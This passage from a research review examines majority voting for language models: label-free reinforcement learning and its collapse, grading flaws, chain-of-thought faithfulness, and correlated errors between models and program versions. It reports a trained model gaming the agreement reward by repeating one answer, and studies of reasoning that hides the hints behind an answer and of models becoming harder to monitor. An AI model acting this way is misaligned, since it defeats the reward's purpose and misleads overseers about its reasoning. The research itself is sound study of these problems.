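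4. Update the model on 32 of the responses, and repeat with new samples.

Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Single samples from the trained model were right more often than the original model's vote over 64 samples, even though the training labels came only from votes.

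Part of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers within the token limit rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty can't have caused all its failures. After training on the easiest problems alone, it got 71.2% of them right, and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072.

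Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can work with poor labels. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong response deserves a reward of 0, and it gets one whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is wrong too. They call this a "lucky hit", and it depends on wrong answers being scattered. Here are three invented sets of eight samples for a question whose right answer is 12:

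| Eight samples | Label | Collision index | Rewards that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ×2, and 12, 9, 6, 20, 7 and 30 once each | 15 | 0.05 | 5 of 8 |
| 15 ×4, 12 ×3, 9 ×1 | 15 | 0.6 | 1 of 8 |
| 15 ×8 | 15 | 1 | 0 of 8 |

Lucky hits don't teach a model the right answer to a question whose label is wrong. In the top row, only the two responses that answer 15 earn a reward. The right answer gets 0, as do the wrong answers other than 15, so the update makes 15 more likely. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in a simplified model with a reward for agreement, training without enough exploration almost always ends with the answer that was most likely at the start. If a model learns to answer such a question correctly, the improvement has to come from training on other questions. In the bottom row, all the rewards are equal, so a method that compares responses within the group can't use them to correct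 the unanimous mistake.

### When agreement becomes the target

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used almost the same reward on larger problem sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 responses per problem and tested it on held-out contest problems. Trained on MATH or older AIME problems, the model at its peak did about as well as one trained on true answers. Trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it also did about as well at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then became much less accurate.

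As accuracy fell, agreement with the majority rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the task it was given, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Agreement among samples from such a model is no evidence of whether the answers are correct.

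Training on a small test set seems to prevent this kind of collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer to nearly every problem but stayed accurate. They suggest that the reward stops changing the model once every problem has a stable majority answer, whereas a large collection keeps supplying new disagreements to eliminate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that training succeeds early and then collapses, and that small datasets prevent the collapse.

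Even without a general collapse, average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem during TTRL training. Across three models and two benchmarks, they classed 0.7% of problems as newly learned and 21.6% as degraded. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because "learned" covers only problems that the model could not solve before, while "degraded" covers declines on problems that it could. Most of the degradation occurred in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for this model, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

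Among the MATH-500 problems on which Llama got worse or was always wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never in the final third. Lin and colleagues found that the model seldom recovered on a problem after a wrong answer took over, because each update then strengthened that answer.

Programs show a similar loss. Launer and colleagues rewarded programs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct for producing the outputs chosen by functional majority voting. Trained on all of LiveCodeBench with 128 programs per problem, the model changed as follows:

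| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One program is right | 30.8% | 36.9% |
| The program chosen by voting is right | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| At least one of 64 programs is right | 48.9% | 45.0% |

A single program became more likely to be correct, but the vote became no more accurate, and fewer problems had any correct program among the 64. The standard errors after training are about four percentage points, so this last drop, shown in the bottom row, could be noise, but the same measure fell in all four versions of the experiment. Launer and colleagues conclude that training mostly gave single samples the accuracy that voting already provided. They attribute this to the model's wrong programs, which often behaved alike and so earned rewards.

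In a separate test, the model trained on half of the problems and attempted the other half. Its accuracy on the new problems rose from 31.6% to 34.3%, also within the margin of error.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so true answers for 1% of the training problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Taking the labels from the original model instead of the one being trained also kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. When the model trained only on the third of problems with the largest majorities, which requires no true answers, it kept improving through three passes over the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the model being trained, or takes it from a different view of the same data.

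Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, monitors how often a problem's majority answer changes between training steps. While it changes often, the method reduces the rewards and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. If one answer later dominates a problem that was once contested, it skips many of the updates for that problem. The method doesn't know whether the dominant answer is right, so it may also hold back some good updates. Overall it still helped, as these average accuracies over four mathematics benchmarks show:

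| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

For Llama, the share of degraded problems fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, which is still far more than the share it learned.

A third approach rewards variety directly. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority label discards every other answer, including correct ones, and its method adds a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang calculated how large such a bonus must be to prevent collapse. Common training methods divide the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. A bonus added before this division must have a weight above $1/\log(G-1)$ for groups of $G$ samples, while one added afterwards needs about two to three times that weight. A setting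 that prevents collapse in one program may therefore fail in another.

Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 and found that adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse. Compared with plain TTRL, more problems had a right answer among 32 samples, but a single sample was right less often. They also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the answers' order of probability, so it cannot make a correct minority answer win the vote, though it can keep that answer available.

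Overturning a wrong majority requires evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the votes with external tools before training on them, so a less common answer that passes the check can beat a popular wrong one.

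## Agreement on the answer without agreement on the reasons

The training methods described above reward a response for its final answer, whatever its reasoning, and voting also counts responses by their final answers. Samples can therefore all give the same answer even when their reasons conflict, contain an error or stay hidden. This *unfaithful agreement* is like the agreement between programs that give the same output on every test but differ on other inputs.

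### Three kinds of unfaithful agreement

Samples can agree on an answer but give incompatible reasons for it. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord must return a deposit, and all eight samples answer yes. In five, the reason given is that the lease was never valid, so the landlord has no right to keep the money. In the other three, it is that the lease is valid and one of its clauses requires repayment. At least one of these arguments is wrong, and the tenant needs to know which, because the validity of the lease may also determine whether the tenant still owes rent.

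Samples may also share an invalid step. If a model is asked to simplify 16/64, eight samples could each cross out the 6s and get 1/4, which is right by coincidence. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but 12/24 is one half.

In other cases, the written reasoning does not show what produced the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C. All eight samples choose C, each with a plausible derivation that never mentions the professor, but the model would have chosen B without the remark. A careful reader could find the conflict over the lease and the bad cancellation, but could not detect the remark's effect from these eight derivations. A bias toward options in certain positions would be just as hard to see.

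In each example, the software discards the reasoning and counts only the final answers, so it finds 100% agreement, as it would for eight sound derivations. This does no harm to someone who only needs the value of 16/64, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the method on another fraction or has to justify a decision to a patient or a court.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Grading whole proofs can reveal errors that checking only the final answer would miss. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five models released in 2025, including GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models did almost perfectly on proofs that follow a standard method. On analysis problems, their average scores were often high, at about 0.88 out of 1, but fewer proofs reached the 0.9 needed to pass. Many had the right general idea but failed on the exact logical steps. Newer models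 have since overtaken all five, so these scores don't show the current error rate.

More recent models still overlook flawed reasoning when the answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) broke the reasoning in correct solutions to maths problems without changing the answer. They deleted a fact from the question, shuffled the steps, removed an essential step or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. Claude Fable 5 did best but still gave full marks to 17% of the broken solutions. GPT-5 gave full marks to 48%, and the older o1 to 75%. Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems.

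The models often seem to check the answer instead of the steps. Sun and colleagues tested this on solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted. They replaced each model's internal activations for the final number with those for a number one higher. This reversed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, although the written steps stayed the same.

Some of the missed flaws are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The broken solution justified 20 trucks with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The grade was generous, but it had some basis, because the solution does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. Mathematicians also skip steps in ordinary writing, and the 195 people who took an easier version of the test did little better than chance at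 noticing a missing step. The rates therefore depend partly on how strict a grader should be.

They also measure how often graders miss a flaw, not how often models write one. But anyone who has a model read the samples before trusting a vote relies on such a grader, and asking it several times may not help. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a student's proof that applied a valid theorem to a wrongly defined graph. The grading model gave credit for later steps, which all depended on the faulty definition. Its judgement was nearly the same across repeated samples, so a majority vote could not have corrected it.

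### Merging the steps of several samples

*Reasoning Consensus*, the method described earlier that sometimes overturns close votes, compares the steps as well as the answers. It takes three responses from each of four open models and combines them in one graph:

1. A language model splits each response into steps, such as facts, inferences and a conclusion, and links each step to the earlier ones it rests on.
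2. Software converts the steps to embeddings and groups similar ones from different responses.
3. A language model decides which steps in each group make the same claim, and the software merges those.
4. The software weights each merged step by how many responses state it and how well supported its premises are.

The weight of a fact is the share of responses that state it. For any other step $c$, the weight is

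$$W(c) = \alpha(c)\,\max_{h}\,\phi(h)$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of responses that state the step, $h$ is one set of premises from which they derive it, and $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of those premises. If 8 of 12 responses state a step and its best-supported premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step has a weight of about 0.33. The method returns the answer with the highest weight, and it can also show the best-supported argument for each rival answer.

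The graph can show that responses reached the same answer by different arguments. Nine of the 12 responses to a question about a quantum measurement gave a probability of 1/3. Four normalised the state, took its inner product with the relevant vector and squared the result. Another four projected the unnormalised state and divided the projection's squared length by the state's, which gave 2/6. The two calculations are compatible, so their agreement is some extra evidence for the answer. It is better evidence about the arithmetic than about the physics, because both use the same rule for turning a quantum state into a probability.

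A graph can also show where responses disagree. One tax question asked whether Alice is related to Bob under a rule that covers a child of the taxpayer's brother or sister. Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, so the answer is yes if Bob is the taxpayer. Eight responses treated Alice as the taxpayer and answered no, while four correctly answered yes. The majority vote and the answer chosen from the graph were both wrong, but a reader can see from the graph that the responses disagree about who the taxpayer is.

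The paper attributes the mistake about Alice to all eight responses, but in the graph only three contain that step. The others may have worded it differently or left it implicit. Merging steps, like merging answers, requires a rule for what counts as equivalent, and a strict rule can make a shared error look less common than it is. Eighteen students checked a sample of the merged pairs and judged that 83% made the same claim.

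The same students tried to find the main argument for an answer and the point where the responses diverged. They were right 82% of the time whether they used the graph or a vote tally with the 12 full responses, but the graph reduced the median time per question from 5.1 minutes to 3.4.

A step with wide support can still be wrong. One medical question described a newborn with a gap in the abdominal wall to the right of the navel and asked for the most likely heart finding. Six of the 12 responses called the gap an omphalocele, a condition that often occurs with heart defects. It was a gastroschisis, which usually does not, and the right answer was a normal heart examination. The method chose that answer although the vote went seven to five against it. But the argument it displayed called the gap an omphalocele in one step and a gastroschisis in its conclusion. The graph can join steps from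 different responses, so it can present an argument that no single response made. Its weights measure how many responses support a step, so an error that several models share also gains weight.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Comparing the steps that models write helps only to the extent that those steps are *faithful*, meaning that they correspond to the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so researchers look for inconsistent behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists several signs. For example, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and support it with a different argument each time.

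*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on questions with added hints about the answer. When a model used a hint, its written reasoning often did not mention it. Samples in a vote share a prompt, so a hint that sways one will probably sway the others and raise agreement, often without being mentioned in the reasoning.

Reasoning models seem more open about such influences than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning, though the study used only one kind of hint and one benchmark. But *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that a model can act on harmful reasoning and then give a harmless-looking explanation.

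Readers can also misjudge how a model uses its own text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from reasoning chains by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and regenerated a later sentence to see whether it changed. They asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had caused the change. The participants were right 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

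The task is narrower than following an argument, however. In the paper's example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and removing it changed what the model wrote next, though not necessarily its answer. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting the effect of particular sentences, but the written argument may still affect the result.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and to some changes in model design. As a model relies less on its written steps, those steps reveal less about how it found the answer, even when every step is valid.

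### Whether more samples change faithfulness

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested four models on 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples per problem. Mehta also asked each model for the answer alone, at a temperature of zero, and counted a chain of reasoning as faithful if its answer differed from this direct answer, on the theory that the reasoning must then have made a difference. The table gives the accuracy of the vote and the share of chains counted as faithful, both in per cent.

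| Model | Accuracy: 1 sample | 5 | 20 | "Faithful": 1 sample | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 54 | 51 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 27 | 89 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 44 | 48 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 | 86.0 | 83.0 | 26 | 21 | 22 |

This is a poor measure of faithfulness. If the model can solve a problem with or without the chain, the chain counts as unfaithful even if the model followed every step. A chain also counts as faithful if a careless slip changes its answer. In one of Mehta's examples, a chain adds 48 and 24 and gets 62. If the direct answer was the correct 72, the slip would have raised the score. Mehta acknowledges that the test shows whether reasoning was necessary, not whether it caused the answer, and that a "faithful" chain can contain errors.

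The model writes each chain separately, with the same prompt and settings, so the average score over 20 chains should also match the average over one, apart from chance. It roughly does for three of the models, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it rises from 27% to 89%, far more than chance would explain with 100 problems. Mehta suggests that the model overthinks when it has to produce several chains, but the model never sees its other chains.

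A fault in collecting or reading the direct answers is a more likely explanation, since a missing answer matches nothing, so every chain counts as faithful. The accuracy figures also look odd. No whole number of right answers out of 100 gives 74.3%, so the results must leave out some problems. The 78% figure is low for such models on school maths, given how well the models Sun and colleagues tested did on a set that included harder problems.

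Even without these faults, 100 problems would be too few to support firm conclusions. Claude's fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Of the eight changes in accuracy, only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples has a p-value below 0.05, and that is before correcting for multiple comparisons. The study therefore provides no good evidence that drawing more samples makes reasoning more or less faithful. Voting might still favour faithful or unfaithful chains, but testing that would require comparing the chains that gave the winning answer with the rest, and Mehta averaged over all of them.

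### Repeated answers from an unfinished chain

To save tokens, some systems prompt the model for an answer partway through its reasoning. The software adds a phrase such as "Final Answer:" to the chain so far and records the model's answer. If several of these *probes* in a row return the same answer, the software stops the chain and accepts it. Unlike the samples in a vote, the probes all read the same chain, with a little more text each time, so their agreement shows only that one line of reasoning keeps leading to the same answer.

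Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, examined 134 cases in which the probes agreed on a wrong answer. Two annotators labelled each case:

| What the probes had agreed on | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer on which the reasoning had settled | 24.6% |
| An answer on which the reasoning had not yet converged | 56.7% |
| A product of the probe's format | 18.7% |

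All the cases come from one 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 with a limit of 3,072 tokens, and the rule for agreement required only a few matching probes. Mo and colleagues point out that unfinished answers are most common under such a short limit, so the shares may differ in other settings.

The main cause is that a probe forces the model to give an answer whether or not it has worked one out. Early in a chain, the model gives a placeholder, which can stay the same for a long time. On one trigonometry problem, the model gave 0 as its answer to 27 consecutive probes, over nearly half of the chain, before it worked out the correct answer, -24/25. On another problem, which asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, it answered "D" for more than two thirds of the chain, although the question had no answer options.

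Changing the wording of the probe shows that many of the answers are placeholders. Mo and colleagues put two differently worded probes to the same unfinished chains, and the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the chain and 16% of the time in the final third. If the reasoning had already reached a wrong answer, both probes should usually have returned it.

Stopping a chain at the first sign of agreement lowers accuracy. In 1,500 chains, the first answer to appear in three consecutive probes without a hedging word such as "wait" was right 50.5% of the time, while the completed chains were right 90.7% of the time. Requiring more agreement reduces this loss but saves fewer tokens. Requiring 12 matching probes saved 32% of tokens, and 216 of the 2,045 stops accepted an answer that the chain later changed. The chain ended with the right answer in 155 of those cases and changed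 a right answer to a wrong one in only 16.

Stopping early can work with a signal other than agreement. A method called DEER stops the reasoning when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break. At a saving of 28%, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while the best of 3,520 agreement-based rules lowered it by 6.0.

Like blank labels, placeholders could also enter an ordinary vote if software forces an answer from samples that reach the token limit.

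## Asking different models instead of the same one

Samples from one model can all repeat a mistake because they are drawn from the same answer probabilities. A second model, trained separately, may have different ones. In the earlier example with easy, hard and trap questions, eight unanimous samples were right 87.5% of the time, and drawing 64 did not help. Suppose a second model has the same mix of question types, but its trap questions are independent of the first model's. If eight samples from each model all agree, the answer is right at least 98% of the time. However, all 16 agree on only 22% of the questions, compared with 53% for eight samples from one model. If both models instead tend to give the same wrong answers to the same questions, accuracy when all 16 agree stays at 87.5%.

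### Program versions that failed together

Software engineers tested this idea with human programmers long before language models could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. The case for this method depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each fails on one input in a thousand, two particular versions should fail together on only one in a million.

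*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumption. Students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 output values differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

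Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared education does not explain the joint failures.

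One of these faults occurred when the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students computed the angle at one of the points and checked whether it was zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. In another shared mistake, four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe at limited precision, but this made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

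Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers their objections. The critics argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that this experiment never tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults can't show that, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that again rejected independence and whose team included one of the critics.

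A critic objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a majority output has also failed, which is fair for a program that has to keep running. The objection matters more for voting on answers than it did for missile software, because someone deciding whether to trust an answer can treat disagreement as a warning, so matching errors are the dangerous ones.

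Voting still helped a great deal. The reply gives average failure rates of 700 per million inputs for a single version and 40 per million for three versions voting, a reduction of about 94%. If the versions had failed independently at the measured rates, the vote would have failed on about one input per million, so the actual rate was nearly 40 times as high. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

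### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Of these, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

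Twenty-one programs failed on at least one input. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Such matches were only modestly less common between programs from different agent systems (87 of 158 pairs, or 55%) than between programs from the same system (34 of 52, or 65%).

Most of the shared failures come from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many computed the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly rejects them.

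Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio of the 48 programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a trio with majority voting failed 131 times. Much of this drop comes from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Any two sound programs outvote it. Without it, the average for a single program would be 173, not far above the trios' 131. The trios that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, so voting removed the isolated faults and left the common one almost untouched. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million tests.

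A single specification may happen to contain an unusually tempting mistake. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more ground, with twelve models, 224 contest problems and five programming languages. They first removed programs that failed three basic tests. They then measured how much of the gain that voting would bring under independence it actually brought:

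| Programs in the vote | From at least two models | All from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 44% | 27% |
| Five | 44% | 24% |

Mixing models recovered more of the possible gain, though still less than half. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Manual inspection also showed that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

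Groups of five from one model were correct slightly more often than mixed groups (94% to 91%), even though they gained less from the vote. This is probably because stronger models more often supplied enough programs that passed the filter to form a group, so they are over-represented in the single-model groups.

### Hard questions and matching mistakes

Two models can fail on the same questions without sharing any bias, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time on the easy half of a test and 55% of the time on the hard half, with independent errors on any given question. Each is wrong 30% of the time overall, and both are wrong on 15.25% of the questions, compared with the 9% expected from multiplying their overall error rates. Their errors have a correlation of 0.30.

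If $\theta$ is the probability that a model gets a particular question wrong, the chance that two such models both get a random question wrong is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the naive prediction, here 0.09, and the second is the variance in difficulty, here 0.0625. Any variation in difficulty raises the number of joint failures. Knight and Leveson suspected a similar effect when their students named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest. Nogueira and colleagues reduced the effect by reporting ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but difficulty still varies within each group.

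Adjusting for difficulty means calculating the expected rate of joint failures question by question instead of from the overall error rates. In the example, this raises the expected rate from 9% to 15.25%, and the excess disappears. With real models, the result depends on the measure of difficulty. If a question counts as hard because most models get it wrong, a misconception that all the models share will look like difficulty, and the adjustment will remove the effect it was meant to reveal.

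For a vote, it is more useful to ask whether the wrong answers match. *LLMs as a Jury* separates the two effects in a simple model of a panel. The panel has $M$ models with average accuracy $a$, and each question has its own difficulty, which varies just enough to give the models' errors a correlation of $\rho$. A model that errs gives one particular tempting answer with probability $s$, and otherwise an answer that no other model gives. The probability that the whole panel agrees on a wrong answer is then

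$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the chance that all the models err, and $s^M$ is the chance that they then all pick the tempting answer. Take four models with 70% accuracy. If their errors were independent, all four would err on 0.8% of the questions. If shared difficulty gives their errors a correlation of 0.3, all four err on 6.6%. The panel is then unanimously wrong on 0.4% of the questions if a wrong model gives the tempting answer half the time, and on 4.3% if it does so 90% of the time.

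Different models often give the same wrong answer, even when many wrong answers are possible. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that when more than one model got a MATH competition problem wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this, because a maths problem has no short list of options that would make models likely to match by chance. The paper cites Kim and colleagues (2025) for the same tendency, and Goel and colleagues (2025) for the finding that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

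If that trend holds, asking a second model will help less with each generation. In the programs that Nogueira and colleagues studied, however, stronger models tended to fail in more distinctive ways, although repeated programs from any one of them still failed alike. On their scale, where 0 means independent failures, the pair with the most similar failures, both weak models, scored 2.40, while GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80.

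### Five ways of voting on yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether voting can identify correct answers when there is no other way to check them. They used five open models from three families (Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B and 120B, and Qwen3-32B and 235B). They asked 100 factual questions, 100 common-sense questions, 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered each question 25 times, and the researchers counted the votes both for each model alone and for all five together, a pool of 125.

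They compared five rules. One was majority vote, and another took the most confident answer. Two weighted each vote, one by the model's stated confidence and the other by how popular the model expected the answer to be. The fifth, called Surprisingly Popular, picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes but the average prediction is that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule correctly chooses it. This works if a minority knows the truth and expects to be outvoted.

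None of the rules consistently beat a single answer. On the factual questions, for example, a majority vote within one model changed accuracy by -0.1 to 5.9 percentage points, and on the forecasts every rule did about as well as a coin toss. But each set had 100 questions or fewer, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

Some of the failures also have special causes. The models' single answers to the 35 expert questions were right only 10% to 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models answered correctly, so the set favours questions that mislead models. On the common-sense questions, GPT-oss-20B was right in 62.5% of single answers but only 38.9% of majority votes. For that to happen, the right answer must have received an average of at least 39% of the votes on the questions that the majority got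 wrong. Votes that close should often flip when repeated, but the winning answer changed between two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases on this set. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in how the software collected single answers and majority votes.

In one experiment with no right answers, researchers showed five models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. This measure already discounts the agreement that arises when two models both favour the same letter, so these models must have reacted to particular strings in similar ways. Two models with no knowledge of a subject may therefore make the same guess. However, only one pair reached 0.35, and the five models include two pairs from the same family.

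### A panel of four models

*LLMs as a Jury* reports much better results from asking Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 to solve each problem once, without seeing one another's work. These are the rates at which all four agreed and were wrong:

| Benchmark | Questions | All four agree | Agree and wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
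| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 26.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 85.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 93.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 53.4% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 13.1% | 3.0% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 48.0% | 14.3% | 29.8% |

The paper summarises the contrast between subjects as six unanimous errors on 198 GPQA questions and none on 530 mathematics problems. But its figures for MATH-500 imply two such errors, and the panel was unanimously wrong more often on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, than on GPQA. The last column gives a more useful figure. The panel agreed on only about 26 GPQA questions, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers there were wrong.

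Three of the six answers, described earlier, differed from the key only in format or units. One of the other three is a clearer case of a shared assumption. The question asked how many revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a machine that speeds up particles with an alternating voltage. All four models answered 2,500, but the key gives 3,536, larger by a factor of √2.

The factor of √2 suggests that the four models wrongly assumed the particle always crosses the gap between the electrodes at peak voltage. The particle gains energy at each crossing, and the gain depends on the voltage at that moment. If it crosses an eighth of a cycle away from the peak, the voltage is lower by a factor of √2, so it needs √2 times as many revolutions as it would at the peak. Assuming peak voltage is a standard simplification, and models that learned physics from similar textbooks could all make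 it.

The figures for the two multiple-choice sets may be unreliable. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, which is low for such models on a test where guessing gives 25%. The paper describes matching answers by option letter, but its examples of GPQA errors are written answers. The software may therefore have treated some equivalent answers as different and marked some correct ones wrong.

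Several results support the claim that different models help. On OlympiadBench, the panel picked a correct answer from 12 Qwen3-235B candidates 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a vote among the candidates. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different developers. All three correlations include the effect of some questions being harder than others for all models.

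Another model may also help simply because it is more accurate. To rule this out, the paper compared mixed panels with repeated samples from the same four models, averaged so that individual answers were equally accurate in both conditions. Mixing raised accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, but by no more than 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA, where some mixed panels did slightly worse. On AIME 2024, agreement among one model's samples was the better guide to which answers were right, although the mixed panels got more answers right.

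On five benchmarks, asking two of the four models first and the others only when the first two disagreed gave the same accuracy as asking all four. This took an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500. The approach also works for programs. On HumanEval+, the four models' programs behaved alike on 147 of 164 tasks. The pass rate was 95.2% on those tasks and 52.9% on the other 17.

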